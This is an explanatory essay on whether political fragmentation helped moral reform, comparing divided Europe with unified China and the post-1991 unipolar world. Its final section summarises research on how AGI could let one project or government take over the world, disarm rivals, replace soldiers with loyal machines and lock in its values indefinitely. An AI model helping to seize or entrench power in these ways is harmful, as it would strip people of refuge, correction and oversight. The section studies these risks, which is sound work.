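Between AD 0 and 1800, one authority ruled all of China proper for a total of 1,008 years. Europe had 37 states in 600 and 114 in 1300. Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, explain the difference with a model of outside threats. China's main danger came from steppe horsemen to its north. Small states lacked the resources to hold off such a severe threat, which favoured a single empire that pooled them. Europe faced weaker attackers from several directions, including Vikings, Magyars and Muslim armies, and an empire with one centre had trouble defending every frontier. In the Chinese records, each additional nomadic attack per decade was associated with a rise of 6.3 to 8.3 percentage points in the long-run probability that China was unified.

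In the model, an empire avoids wasteful competition between its parts, so it can tax people lightly and its population grows faster in peacetime. In 1750 European states collected an average of 58 grams of silver per person in tax, and China about 12. But when an empire collapses, the whole region collapses, while in a divided region other states can survive when one falls. China lost roughly a third of its people between 1223 and 1292, during the Mongol conquest.

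In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that Europe's failure to reunite after Rome fell was the most important precondition for modern economic growth. He points out that Rome ruled more than 80 per cent of Europe's population, while no later power ruled more than about 20 per cent. He examines seven occasions between the sixth and the early nineteenth centuries when a comparable empire might have formed, and finds that it was unlikely each time.

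Koyama (2021), in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, a review of Scheidel's book, describes how division left European kings too weak to tax without consent. They had to bargain with nobles, and parliaments grew out of the bargaining. Parliaments may matter more for moral reform than economic growth does, since British abolitionists needed a parliament to petition. A parliament can keep working in a country without rivals, so division may have helped to create such checks on rulers without being necessary to keep them.

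### Refuge for people and books

The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that Europe's division made it hard to suppress new ideas. In *Creativity, Diversity, and Technological Development*, he writes that thinkers could move around Europe "so that no single ruler could control them". They could also send their manuscripts abroad. In a VoxEU column based on his book *A Culture of Growth* (2016), Mokyr gives the example of Galileo, whose work the Catholic Church had banned. Publishers printed his *Dialogue* in Protestant Strasbourg in 1635 and his *Discourses* in Leiden, also a Protestant city, in 1638.

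Mokyr, like Hume, does not think division alone was enough. India, the Middle East and Africa were also divided for long periods. European scholars had an unusual advantage because they shared Latin and a habit of writing to one another across borders, in a community they called the Republic of Letters. An author banned by one ruler could therefore still reach readers across the continent. Chinese scholars also shared a written language, but Koyama notes that the Qing dynasty (1644–1912) often persecuted them for what they wrote.

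A French book on colonialism shows how a banned moral argument could be printed abroad and smuggled back into France. The *Histoire des deux Indes*, which the priest Guillaume-Thomas Raynal compiled with Denis Diderot and others, first appeared anonymously in the early 1770s, and the French government banned it in 1772. Raynal had a more radical edition printed in Geneva in 1780. According to the historian Alessandro Stanziani's *Bondage*, this edition clearly incited slaves to revolt. In 1781 the high court in Paris had the book burned and ordered Raynal's arrest. He fled abroad, and the government let him return three years later. Meanwhile, smugglers had helped make his book one of the most popular banned works in the country.

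Revolutionary France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794. Readers had known Raynal's arguments for two decades, and foreign printers had kept the case against slavery in circulation. The immediate cause, however, was a revolt in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, and France's rivals added to the urgency. French officials in the colony had freed the slaves in 1793, partly to win their help against Spain and Britain.

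Borders could also limit migration. Delabastita, Hoste and Maes (2026), in *Political fragmentation and the spatial allocation of human capital*, studied migration between 1500 and 1800 among scholars, artists, clergy, inventors and merchants notable enough to have left a biographical record. Migration between two regions was on average 172 per cent higher if they belonged to the same state. When two regions came under one ruler, migration between them rose by about 90 per cent over the following century.

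This makes it doubtful that European thinkers moved freely, but it doesn't refute the argument about refuge. A dissident needs one border that the police will not cross, even if that border discourages everyone else from moving. The study also infers migration from where people were born and died, so Raynal, who was born in southern France and died near Paris, would count as having moved only within France.

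### What the evidence measures

Most of the statistical evidence concerns science and wealth. *The Republic of Letters and the Rise of the West* (Melillo, Pascali and colleagues, 2026) used a collection of 81,765 letters to trace when scholarly correspondence reached different parts of Europe. Joining the network nearly doubled a place's number of applied scientists, such as engineers and cartographers, after about thirty years. The increase was concentrated in places that exchanged letters about science and technology, and letters about religion or philosophy had no detectable effect on it.

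Nobody has run the same test on laws against torture, slavery or religious persecution. Researchers could, for example, check whether towns that received letters about philosophy petitioned earlier for toleration. But this would compare places within a divided Europe, so even a positive result could not show what would have happened in a united one. Letters might have travelled faster through a single empire with a good postal service, though its censors could also have stopped them everywhere.

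Religious toleration is the reform most clearly connected with division, because people persecuted by one ruler could take their skills to another. Timing is a problem for any broader claim. A review of Scheidel's book in Reason asks why, if division was the key to innovation, the results took so long to appear. The same question applies to moral reform, since Europe had been divided for more than a thousand years when Denmark became the first European state to ban the Atlantic slave trade, in 1792. Division may have helped, but something else must explain why reform came when it did.

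### War, persecution and slaving

Wars between settled states were more common in Europe than in China, but the deadliest wars were mostly Chinese. Ko and colleagues count five wars in China before 1750 that killed more than five million people, and two in Europe, though all such figures are very uncertain. Unity reduced the number of wars but made the collapse of a government more dangerous.

European division also gave rulers reasons to persecute. In 1685 Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in France because he wanted one faith in his kingdom. He had also long regarded French Protestants as possible allies of his enemies. More than 150,000 Protestants fled, mostly to Protestant states. Competition between churches could be just as harmful. In 2018 the economists Peter Leeson and Jacob Russ found that witch trials were most intense where Catholics and Protestants competed for followers. They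 argued that each church prosecuted witches to advertise its power against the devil.

Rivalry also pushed European states into overseas conquest and slaving. In an essay for Rorotoko, Scheidel traces colonisation and slavery to the same division he credits with Europe's growth. Even Brandenburg, then a minor German power, founded a company in 1682 that traded in slaves.

A Chinese emperor could end an overseas venture more easily than a European king could. In the early fifteenth century the Ming dynasty sent huge fleets as far as East Africa, then stopped when opinion at court changed. Scheidel uses these voyages to show how a monopoly on decisions can end exploration. Such a monopoly would have helped against the Atlantic slave trade, which no single European king could have ended by withdrawing.

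### Freeing China's outcasts

Chinese emperors also reformed without a foreign example. Under the Ming and Qing dynasties, the law classed several groups as "debased people" and barred them from the examinations that led to public office. Many inherited this status. *The Legal and Social Status of Theatrical Performers in Beijing* (Ye 2003) describes how the Yongzheng emperor began to free some of these groups from it in 1723.

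The first were hereditary musicians in the northern provinces of Shanxi and Shaanxi. An official, Nian Xi, told the emperor that they were descended from men who had stayed loyal to their ruler during a coup three centuries earlier. The victor had condemned these men's wives and daughters to prostitution, "generation after generation". Nian argued that the punishment was unjust and did the state no good. The emperor agreed. Four months later another official proposed freeing the "fallen people" and "beggar households" of Shaoxing, in the east. The Board of Rites, the ministry responsible, objected that these people would lose their livelihoods. The emperor told the Board to reconsider because "This is a good thing", and it gave way.

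The World of Chinese's *China's Long Road to Abolishing Slavery* (2023) suggests that the Yongzheng Emperor was more interested in uniform law than in the people he freed. He also wanted the credit. When the official Nian Gengyao fell from favour, the charges against him included trying to claim the reform as his own. A ruler without foreign equals can still care about his reputation among his subjects and officials.

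Emperors could also compare themselves with earlier dynasties. Yongzheng had no reason to defend a punishment that the Ming had imposed. The first Han emperor, who came to power in 202 BC, freed people whom poverty had forced into slavery, perhaps partly to distance himself from the harsh dynasty he had replaced. Such comparisons help less with wrongs that every dynasty has accepted.

Yongzheng's reform was narrow. It gave the freed groups access to respectable occupations but threatened to punish those who willingly kept their old way of life. The category of debased people remained, and it still included actors. According to a story Ye considers reliable, Yongzheng once had an actor beaten to death for asking who held a certain official post. In 1771 his successor allowed descendants of the freed groups to take the examinations only from the fourth generation onward, and only if all their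 relatives had given up debased work.

Still, Europe's competing monarchies were not clearly ahead. In 1723, the year of Yongzheng's first emancipation, Peter the Great turned Russia's household slaves into serfs, which made them liable for the tax that paid for his army.

An earlier Chinese reform shows the risk of having only one government. In AD 9 the emperor Wang Mang banned the sale of slaves, but he withdrew the ban three years later because of opposition. If China had contained several states, one of them might have kept the ban long enough for others to see how it worked.

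### Foreign pressure and the end of legal slavery

The Qing government abolished slavery in 1910, when China was no longer an empire without equals. Foreign powers had repeatedly defeated it and still ran their own consular courts there. *Abolitionist parallels* (Wang, 2025) and *The Abolition of Slavery and the Status of Slaves* (Chevaleyre) both connect abolition with disputes in Shanghai's Mixed Court, where Chinese magistrates and foreign officials heard cases together.

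In the winter of 1905, police from the foreign-run part of Shanghai arrested a Mrs Li for trafficking girls. She said she had bought them from their parents under contracts valid in Qing law. Some of the girls confirmed this, but others said that strangers had abducted them. The British vice-consul sent Mrs Li and the girls to a foreign-run prison, over the Chinese magistrate's objections. Crowds then demanded their release and burned a police station. They had gathered out of anger at foreign control of Chinese subjects, not to oppose slavery.

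Zhou Fu, the viceroy who negotiated with the consuls, afterwards asked the throne to abolish the trade in people. He warned that other countries would now ask questions whenever traffickers crossed a border. European governments had recently agreed to act against the trafficking of women for prostitution, and Siam, now Thailand, had outlawed slavery in 1905. Chinese newspapers reported Siam's reforms, and one presented Siam's new penal code as a step towards ending consular courts there, which Qing reformers also wanted to do in China. In January 1910 the throne approved abolition, with ten regulations to enforce it, on the advice of the Imperial Chinese Commission on Constitutional Government (1910).

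Foreign pressure best explains the timing, although no foreign government appears to have made abolition a formal condition of anything. Officials wanted equal standing and hoped to avoid more disputes like the one in Shanghai. They could also draw on a long Chinese tradition of limiting slavery, and they were already rewriting the criminal law.

The new law did not end the custom of buying girls as servants. Wang argues that Chinese lawyers deliberately kept the definition of domestic servitude vague, so that the state would look humane while households kept their bondmaids. The law did protect some girls from violence. In 1934 the authorities in Yunnan fined a weaver 500 dollars for abusing a 12-year-old he had bought. A similar case reached court that year in Penang, so the custom had also survived under British rule, even though Britain had done the most to spread abolition.

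Foreign pressure had earlier undone a Chinese reform. Yongzheng banned the sale of opium for smoking in 1729, but British merchants later smuggled large quantities into China. When Chinese officials destroyed the merchants' stocks in 1839, Britain went to war. China legalised opium imports in 1858, after losing the first phase of a second war, against Britain and France.

### How far the comparison goes

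China and Europe are only two cases, and they differed in religion, geography, family life and much else. If division had no effect on morals, the divided region would still have adopted any given reform first about half the time. Koyama thinks division mattered but admits that nobody yet knows how much, and that scholars have studied India and the Middle East less closely.

Counting reforms would not answer the question either, because a society with worse practices has more to abolish. China never had anything like the Atlantic slave trade, so it would get no credit for abolishing one. A fairer test would compare how long similar wrongs lasted after people began to object to them, but censors may have destroyed the evidence of those objections.

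No empire has governed the whole world. China had foreign neighbours throughout its history, and in Ko and colleagues' model, an outside threat held the empire together. That threat rewarded military strength but gave Chinese officials little reason to copy the nomads' laws. A world government would have no outsiders, so China's record may make it look safer than it would be. But China's emperors had far fewer officials and less information than a modern state has, which made both their reforms and their mistakes harder to enforce.

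## What happened to reform when one power led the world?

After the Soviet bloc collapsed between 1989 and 1991, no other state came close to matching American power. The years that followed are a partial test of how moral reform fares when one state dominates. Democracy spread more widely than any other reform. Its advocates defend it as ending the wrong of ruling people without their consent. It gained ground quickly in the 1990s but has since lost some of it, and in 2025 the American government ended most of its programmes to promote democracy.

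### A unipolar world, but not a singleton

In *The Unipolar Moment*, the columnist Charles Krauthammer (1990) described a world centred on one unchallenged superpower and its Western allies. He expected this to be brief, and the journalist Fareed Zakaria later recalled that Krauthammer thought Germany and Japan would soon have foreign policies independent of Washington. By 1999 the political scientist Samuel Huntington believed that the unipolar moment had passed, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Superpower's Hubris*. Levitsky and Way (2020), in *The New Competitive Authoritarianism*, estimate that Western liberal dominance lasted about fifteen years. The American military lead lasted longer, and in 2017 the United States still spent three times as much on its forces as China did.

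The United States was never a singleton, because it could not control what other strong states did. It did not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998, or persuade China to allow opposition parties. Levitsky and Way point out that a few states, mostly those with nuclear weapons, oil or a huge domestic market, could remain outright dictatorships without serious consequences. The period is therefore much better evidence about a world with one leading power than about a world authority that no state is outside.

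### Sudden shifts in power

The political scientist Seva Gunitsky argued in *Aftershocks* (2017) that when a great power suddenly rises, other countries adopt its form of government, and when one suddenly declines, they abandon that form. He identified three routes: coercion, inducement (rewards such as aid) and emulation. Simmons and colleagues would count inducement as a kind of coercion. In *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22* (2019), Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues debate his account of the twentieth century with him.

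| Shift in power | What spread | How it spread |
|---|---|---|
| American rise after the First World War | Democracy | Mostly emulation |
| Great Depression and German recovery | Fascism | Inducement and emulation, then conquest |
| American and Soviet victory in 1945 | Democracy and communism | American aid in Western Europe, Soviet force in Eastern Europe |
| Soviet collapse | Democracy | End of Soviet coercion, Western pressure and example |

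If Gunitsky is right, a form of government can spread because the leading country that has it is outdoing its rivals, whatever the merits of the system itself. In the 1930s many people abroad blamed the Depression on the American system and admired Germany's recovery, although Germany never overtook the United States in power.

Democratic waves also partly recede. The hegemon loses interest or influence, and the coalitions that brought down the old rulers break up. Surviving autocrats learn to resist, while hopes fade in countries that lack the institutions to sustain democracy. Gunitsky found that the fascist and communist waves ended differently. Foreign armies destroyed the fascist governments, and force kept the communist ones in place for decades.

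One reviewer, Kyle Lascurettes, objects that political change may have caused much of the Soviet Union's loss of power, rather than the reverse. On the index of national power that Gunitsky uses, the Soviet Union scored higher than the United States in the mid-1980s, and its score fell most steeply between 1990 and 1992, after communist governments in Eastern Europe had begun to collapse. Gunitsky accepts that Soviet reforms may have caused the shock, but replies that its effects on other countries still resembled those of earlier shocks. This defence is reasonable, but so few cases can establish only a rough pattern.

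### Ties to the West

Levitsky and Way, in *Competitive Authoritarianism* (2010), examined how outside pressure worked in particular countries whose governments let the opposition compete in elections but abused state power to gain a large advantage. In Mexico's 1994 election, for example, the ruling party admitted spending 13 times as much as its two main opponents combined. They identified 35 such regimes between 1990 and 1995: 14 in Africa, six each in the Americas, Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, and three in Asia.

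The 2005 article *International Linkage and Democratization* distinguishes leverage, a government's vulnerability to Western pressure, from linkage, the density of its country's ties to the West. It argues that leverage alone was rarely enough to make a country democratic. Linkage worked more consistently because it gave people inside the country a reason to oppose an autocrat. When Guatemala's president tried to seize full power in 1993, business leaders and military officers broke with him partly because they feared for the country's standing with the United States.

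Fifteen of the 35 countries had become democracies by 2008. Only four of the 22 with weaker links to the West had done so, according to the part of the book on *The Dynamics of Competitive Authoritarianism in Low-Linkage Regions*, compared with 11 of the other 13. But van de Walle (2012), in *Between Authoritarianism and Democracy*, points out that richer countries tend to have more links to the West, so wealth might explain part of the difference. He also questions the choice of cases, which leaves out similar regimes in Guatemala, Panama and Nigeria.

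In 2019 there were again 15 democracies among the 35, but not all the same ones. Six other countries had become democracies after 1990 and then slid back. Another four had become fully authoritarian without ever becoming democratic, and ten had stayed roughly as they were. Levitsky and Way blame weaker Western commitment and the arrival of other patrons. Autocrats could escape pressure by changing patrons, much as slave captains had escaped the British navy by changing flags. In the 1990s, foreign pressure had forced Cambodia's ruler, Hun Sen, to allow competitive elections, but with Chinese support he later banned the main opposition party. Nicaragua's government received an estimated $4.5 billion in aid from Venezuela, as well as cheap oil, while it dismantled democracy.

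### Why governments that cheated invited observers

Election monitoring spread quickly, and by 2006 foreign observers covered more than 80 per cent of national elections. Many of the governments that invited them intended to cheat. Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe, Slobodan Milošević in Yugoslavia and Alexander Lukashenko in Belarus all sought reputable observers and then faced international condemnation for fraud.

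In *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma*, Hyde (2011) explains the spread of election observation as signalling. From the 1980s especially, Western governments gave more aid and recognition to countries that seemed to be democratising, but had trouble telling which were sincere. Leaders who meant to hold honest elections invited observers to prove it. Once most of them did, refusing looked like an admission of fraud. Egypt's refusal in 2005 and Iran's in 2009 both made foreigners more suspicious of the results.

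A government that planned to cheat therefore had to weigh the risk that observers would expose it against the risk of losing their approval by keeping them out. Suppose it gains 100 if observers approve the election, gains nothing if it keeps them out, and loses 50 if they expose it. If *p* is the chance that they expose it, inviting them is the better choice when 100 × (1 − *p*) is greater than 50 × *p*, or when *p* is below two-thirds. With these invented figures, even a government that saw a 60% chance of exposure would do better to invite them.

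Unlike Finnemore and Sikkink's account, Hyde's does not depend on campaigners. Governments created the norm while pursuing aid and prestige, and few of them had to believe in it. But observers can still do some good. Hyde compared polling stations in Armenia's 2003 presidential election and found that the incumbent's first-round vote share was about six percentage points lower where observers had visited. The observers had chosen stations almost at random, so this suggests that their presence reduced fraud. Their criticism can also help protesters, as it did in Ukraine in 2004, when the Supreme Court ordered a new vote.

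### Torture after 2001

A dominant power can spread abuses as well as reforms. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons abroad. Its interrogators deprived prisoners of sleep for days and used waterboarding, which simulates drowning. A US Senate committee reported in 2014 that the CIA had held at least 119 people and used what the agency called enhanced interrogation techniques on at least 39 of them. At least 26 of the 119 did not meet the agency's own standard for detention. The Open Society Foundations, an American charity, counted 54 governments that had helped, for example by hosting prisons or handing over suspects.

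The programme seems to have damaged the norm against torture most among governments that took part. The political scientists Averell Schmidt and Kathryn Sikkink found in 2018 that participation was associated with worse treatment of people afterwards, especially in non-democracies. Elsewhere, governments continued to accept the norm in principle. About 125 states belonged to the UN Convention against Torture in 2001, and more than 170 do now.

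*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) found that freedom from torture had declined substantially in 33 countries over the previous decade. The report comes from V-Dem, a Swedish institute that asks thousands of experts to score countries on many aspects of democracy. American conduct after 2001 may have made later abuses easier to excuse, but the decline came years after the United States ended the CIA programme, and it has many possible local causes.

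### Who could correct the United States?

No other state could force the United States to stop torturing prisoners, and most of the pressure came from Americans. Journalists revealed the country's secret prisons, and Congress banned cruel treatment of prisoners in 2005. In 2006 the Supreme Court ruled that the basic protections of the Geneva Conventions applied to prisoners from al-Qaeda, the group behind the September 11 attacks. President Barack Obama ended the programme in 2009, but federal prosecutors never charged a senior official over it.

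Foreign courts had more power over America's allies than over the United States. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Poland had let the CIA hold and mistreat two men on its territory, and Poland paid compensation. An Italian court convicted 23 Americans in their absence for kidnapping a cleric in Milan, but Italy never imprisoned them.

Comparison with other countries also had some influence on American judges. In 2005 the Supreme Court voted five to four to end the death penalty for crimes committed before age 18. The majority observed that no other country still officially allowed it, and said that foreign opinion confirmed their conclusion but did not control it.

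Refuge also still existed, though it was scarce. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting records of most Americans' telephone calls. Several European governments barred the Bolivian president's plane from their airspace because they suspected Snowden was on board. Russia gave him asylum, and in 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records. Snowden had given the documents to journalists before he reached Russia, so the reform did not depend on Russian protection. Russia's government had little respect for privacy, but it was willing to offend the United States when most democracies were not.

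Other states could also make rules without American approval. In 1998, 120 states voted for the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. The United States and six others voted against it. The United States later persuaded about 100 governments to promise not to surrender Americans to the court, and cut military aid to some that refused. The political scientist Judith Kelley found in 2007 that many governments refused partly because they valued the court or thought they should keep their commitments to it. By the start of 2025 the court had 125 members.

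But the court has never tried an American. Its prosecutor stopped giving priority to investigating alleged American torture in Afghanistan in 2021, a year after the United States had imposed sanctions on his predecessor. In 2025 the United States sanctioned the prosecutor and several judges, mainly over the court's case against Israeli leaders. Other states created the court despite American opposition, but they have not been able to make it an effective check on the United States.

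### A world divided over gay rights

Western governments had less success spreading gay rights than spreading elections. In December 2008, 66 states supported a UN statement against violence, discrimination and criminal penalties based on sexual orientation, while about 57 supported an opposing statement. The United States followed other democracies in endorsing the first statement in 2009. The UN Human Rights Council passed its first resolution on the subject in 2011, by 23 votes to 19. In 2022 it renewed the mandate of its expert on the subject by 23 votes to 17.

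The UN had 192 members in 2008, so the 66 supporters made up just over a third, the share at which Finnemore and Sikkink suggest a norm may begin to cascade. The norm did spread, but mostly among states that already leaned towards it. The number of countries where same-sex couples could marry rose from one in 2001, the Netherlands, to nearly 40 by 2025. The number that criminalised gay sex fell from more than 90 in 2006 to about 65. Yet some governments made their laws harsher. Iraq, which the United States had invaded in 2003 and helped to rebuild, introduced prison sentences of 10 to 15 years for gay sex in 2024.

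The international relations scholars Jonathan Symons and Dennis Altman call this norm polarisation. Opponents of gay rights formed their own group, so a government could win praise from some states for the policy that others condemned. In Granovetter's model, each adoption makes the next more likely, but that need not happen if governments care about different audiences. Some may gain approval at home by defying the West.

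### How far has democracy declined?

Nord and colleagues count 36 democracies in 1975, 95 at the peak in 2016, and 87 at the end of 2025. They now count 92 autocracies. The size of the decline depends on how one averages V-Dem's liberal democracy scores, which run from 0 to 1.

| What the average represents | Peak year | Peak score | Fall by 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average country | 2012 | 0.41 | 10% |
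| The average person | 2003 | 0.39 | 30% |
| Countries weighted by the size of their economies | 2000 | 0.60 | More than 36% |

For the average person, democracy has returned to its 1978 level. Much of the difference between this population-weighted average and the average across countries comes from large countries, including India and the United States. India has more than a sixth of the world's people, and V-Dem classes it as an autocracy.

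The fall in the number of democracies is less certain than it looks. Some countries lie so close to the dividing line that the true number in 2025 could be from 74 to 95. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng also argued in 2024 that experts may have become more pessimistic. They found little sign of a global decline in more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections. But Nord and colleagues also report that the number of liberal democracies, which have strong courts, legislatures and civil liberties as well as fair elections, fell from 45 in 2009 to 31 in 2025.

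The United States is no longer among the 31. Its score fell in 2025 to its 1965 level, mainly because civil liberties weakened and Congress did less to restrain the president. The quality of its elections stayed about the same. The decline matters abroad because the United States was the main example other governments were supposed to emulate.

### The American retreat

In early 2025 President Donald Trump's administration paused foreign aid worldwide. It then reportedly ended most of the democracy and human rights projects of the State Department and the aid agency USAID, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Democracy and Human Rights Promotion in the Trump Administration's Foreign Policy*. The Global Democracy Coalition's *When Aid Fades* (2025) estimates that almost 70 per cent of American awards for democracy, rights, governance and peacebuilding were lost. The lost grants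 numbered more than 1,600 and were worth over $14 billion, in more than 120 countries.

The government also stopped criticising most foreign elections. In July 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats not to comment on whether foreign elections were fair, according to Reuters' *Trump administration tells US diplomats abroad not to opine on foreign elections* (2025). The State Department would issue statements about elections only when it saw a clear and compelling foreign policy interest. It justified the guidance on grounds of national sovereignty, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025).

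Congress kept part of the funding. For 2026 it provided $205 million for a human rights and democracy fund that the administration had wanted to eliminate, according to WOLA's *Breaking Down the 2026 Budget*. That was about 40 per cent less than in earlier years. Congress also gave $315 million to the National Endowment for Democracy, a private organisation that supports democratic groups abroad.

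The cuts have already weakened some of the groups that connect local activists to foreign governments. In IFES's *Assessing the Impact of Foreign Aid Rollbacks on Civil Society*, a survey of organisations in 42 countries, 84 per cent of respondents said they had lost money in 2025 because of aid cuts by the United States or other governments. Independent media had received between $135 million and $248 million a year from the United States. Based on 68 interviews and a survey of 177 media outlets and support organisations, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded that the sudden cuts had caused harm and waste. Devex's *How US aid cuts have hit the ballot box* reports that the loss of American funds left local groups in Uganda less able to observe the January 2026 election.

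Much of this evidence comes from organisations that lost funding and have reason to emphasise the damage. It shows that these organisations can do less, but it is too early to know how many governments will behave worse as a result. The cuts also cannot explain why the number of liberal democracies had been falling for more than a decade before 2025.

### Fast reform or shallow reform?

During the Cold War, both superpowers protected friendly dictators. Afterwards, Western governments had less reason to do so, and poor countries with weak opposition movements held competitive elections that they probably would not have held otherwise. But the democratic wave had begun in Portugal in 1974, and much of Latin America became democratic before the Soviet collapse. Rivalry had also encouraged some reforms, such as the American government's support for desegregation. So the years after 1989 do not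 show that reforms generally spread faster under one leading power than under rivalry.

On a less favourable reading, the reforms were shallow because governments were responding to foreign power. They adopted the parts that foreigners could see and reward, especially elections, and kept control of the courts and the press. V-Dem's figures partly support this. Over the past decade, freedom of expression has declined substantially in 44 countries, while elections have become less fair in 22. Yet 15 of Levitsky and Way's 35 countries were democracies in 2019, after Western pressure had weakened. People inside a country can come to value and defend a reform even if outsiders helped to start it.

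The two readings lead to different predictions about the years ahead. If American power mainly helped reforms to begin, its retreat should reduce the number of new reforms, while most established democracies survive. In line with this, only 18 countries were becoming more democratic in 2025, compared with 27 in 2005, and just three of the 18 had begun recently. If governments reformed mainly to please the strongest power, more of them should now also drop elections, beginning with those that depended most on Western support. The number of autocracies without even nominally competitive national elections has risen from 22 to 35 since 2019, which fits the second prediction better.

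A fairer test would compare countries that relied heavily on American aid with equally poor countries that did not. If democracy declines faster in the first group over the next decade, that would suggest those countries' reforms were shallow. But the United States has cut its support while becoming less democratic itself, so researchers will have trouble telling whether other governments are responding to the lost money or to the change in American democracy.

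## Would a single world order after AI lose this correction?

The United States was the leading world power after 1991, but other governments still created a court it opposed, and Russia sheltered a man it wanted to put on trial. Transformative AI might give one government or coalition enough power to prevent such things, making it a singleton. If it kept a wrongful practice, no independent state could show it a better alternative or press it to change.

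### From the first AGI to a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note by the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how a single world order could emerge even if nobody set out to rule the world. The scenario begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

The builders of AGI have to decide whose orders it will follow, and the obvious choice is the board that runs their project. If AGI then speeds up AI research enough, the project may soon have superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. With it, the project could automate almost the whole economy, build an army quickly, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. Other people would then have power only if the project chose to give it back.

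MacAskill and Hadshar think a single world order is more likely the faster AI improves, the longer the rapid progress lasts, and the less the project building it depends on outsiders such as chip-makers. They don't know whether these conditions will hold, since bottlenecks might slow progress and competitors might soon catch up.

A small lead matters more when progress is faster. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival. If capability doubles every month and the rival is still six months behind, the leader is 64 times as capable. But the rival could narrow the gap by stealing the leader's model or learning from its products.

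It also matters who builds the AI. A private company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its own government could take it over first. Other countries could restrain a national project by threatening war or withholding parts for making chips until they got access to the AI. A coalition of governments would be harder to restrain, since it might control the whole chip supply chain and would have fewer outside enemies. Power could also end up with one person. According to *AI-enabled coups*, someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to seize the leading AI country first.

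In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill personally estimates a more than one-in-three chance that an "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely rapid AI progress, will begin within ten years. Such an explosion would not necessarily produce a single world order.

### How AI could keep a government in power

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives four reasons why governments have not lasted and argues that AI could remove each of them.

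| Source of change | Example | How a world authority with AGI might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign states | Military defeat ended Hitler's rule after 12 years | No rival state would remain |
| Ageing and death | China relaxed its controls after Mao died | AI systems do not age, and the authority can copy them |
| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | The authority would be too far ahead for an invention to help its opponents overtake it |
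| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or let it happen | Loyal machines would replace soldiers and officials |

Death may matter less than the table suggests. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if people did not age.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also by MacAskill, explains how an authority could preserve a constitution indefinitely. The authority would train an AGI to understand the constitution and make enforcing it the AGI's goal. The AGI would control the machines that served as soldiers and police, and the authority would store copies of the AGI in many places. As the working versions learned and changed, officials could restart the original to check whether they still followed the constitution. MacAskill compares this to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and asking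 them what the American constitution means.

Copies also protect against small errors. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-million chance of storing a given digit wrongly, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is about three in a trillion.

Values are harder to preserve than data, because a system that governs a changing world has to keep learning, and what it learns may change how it applies its goals. To guard against this, Finnveden and colleagues suggest testing AI systems often, resetting them, and having many copies decide by majority vote. A cautious authority could also keep its systems away from arguments that would make them doubt its founding principles, even if this ended progress in philosophy. That precaution would prevent moral correction, because the authority would treat a sound argument against one of its laws as a fault to repair.

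A government would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. Whether it lasts depends on how fast its risk of losing power falls. If the risk stays at 10 per cent in every period, the government has only about a 12 per cent chance of surviving twenty periods, and it will almost certainly lose power eventually. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves each period, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

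The economist Robin Hanson thinks immortality would do much less to lock in values than William MacAskill expects. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias, 2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change. Software does not age either, but it also changes and decays. Hanson also doubts that one AI system will suddenly leave everyone else behind. AI has advanced quickly since he wrote, but rapid progress by several competitors is not the sudden lead by one system that he doubted.

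Hanson's examples count less against the idea of restarting an original AI, because no firm or nation could ever consult an exact copy of its founders. But nobody has built such a system, and Finnveden and colleagues concede that they cannot exclude every source of drift. They also assume that researchers will learn to make AI reliably pursue the goals they choose. On that assumption, they are especially confident that a society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years if it were willing to give up growth and new technology. They say much less about whether anyone would want to build such a society. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, called lock-in a weak point of his own case in *Weak point in “most important century”* (Cold Takes, 2021) and described his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

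### What the world would lose

Under a singleton, people would have no foreign country to compare with their own, no rival state to press their government and no refuge abroad. If the government became corrupt or collapsed, no healthier state could take its place. MacAskill makes this argument briefly, writing that a world government or a true hegemon would lose "one historically important source of pressure to change".

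Caplan's work on totalitarian states provides some historical support. On Econlib, he asked whether such states had been short-lived by nature or by luck. Nazi Germany lost a war, while the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let people return to fairly normal lives after Mao. According to 80,000 Hours' profile *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan thinks foreign countries influenced these successions because news of life in freer countries gave new leaders a reason to relax their control and a model to follow. Finnveden and colleagues add that, in Caplan's account, Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people elsewhere were obviously "richer and happier".

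Comparison does not always have this effect. North Korea has remained totalitarian for decades beside a much richer South Korea, partly by stopping its people from learning about life there. Caplan's argument also depends mainly on differences in prosperity. A government that makes most of its people rich while abusing a minority might not lose faith in itself when it looks at a kinder neighbour.

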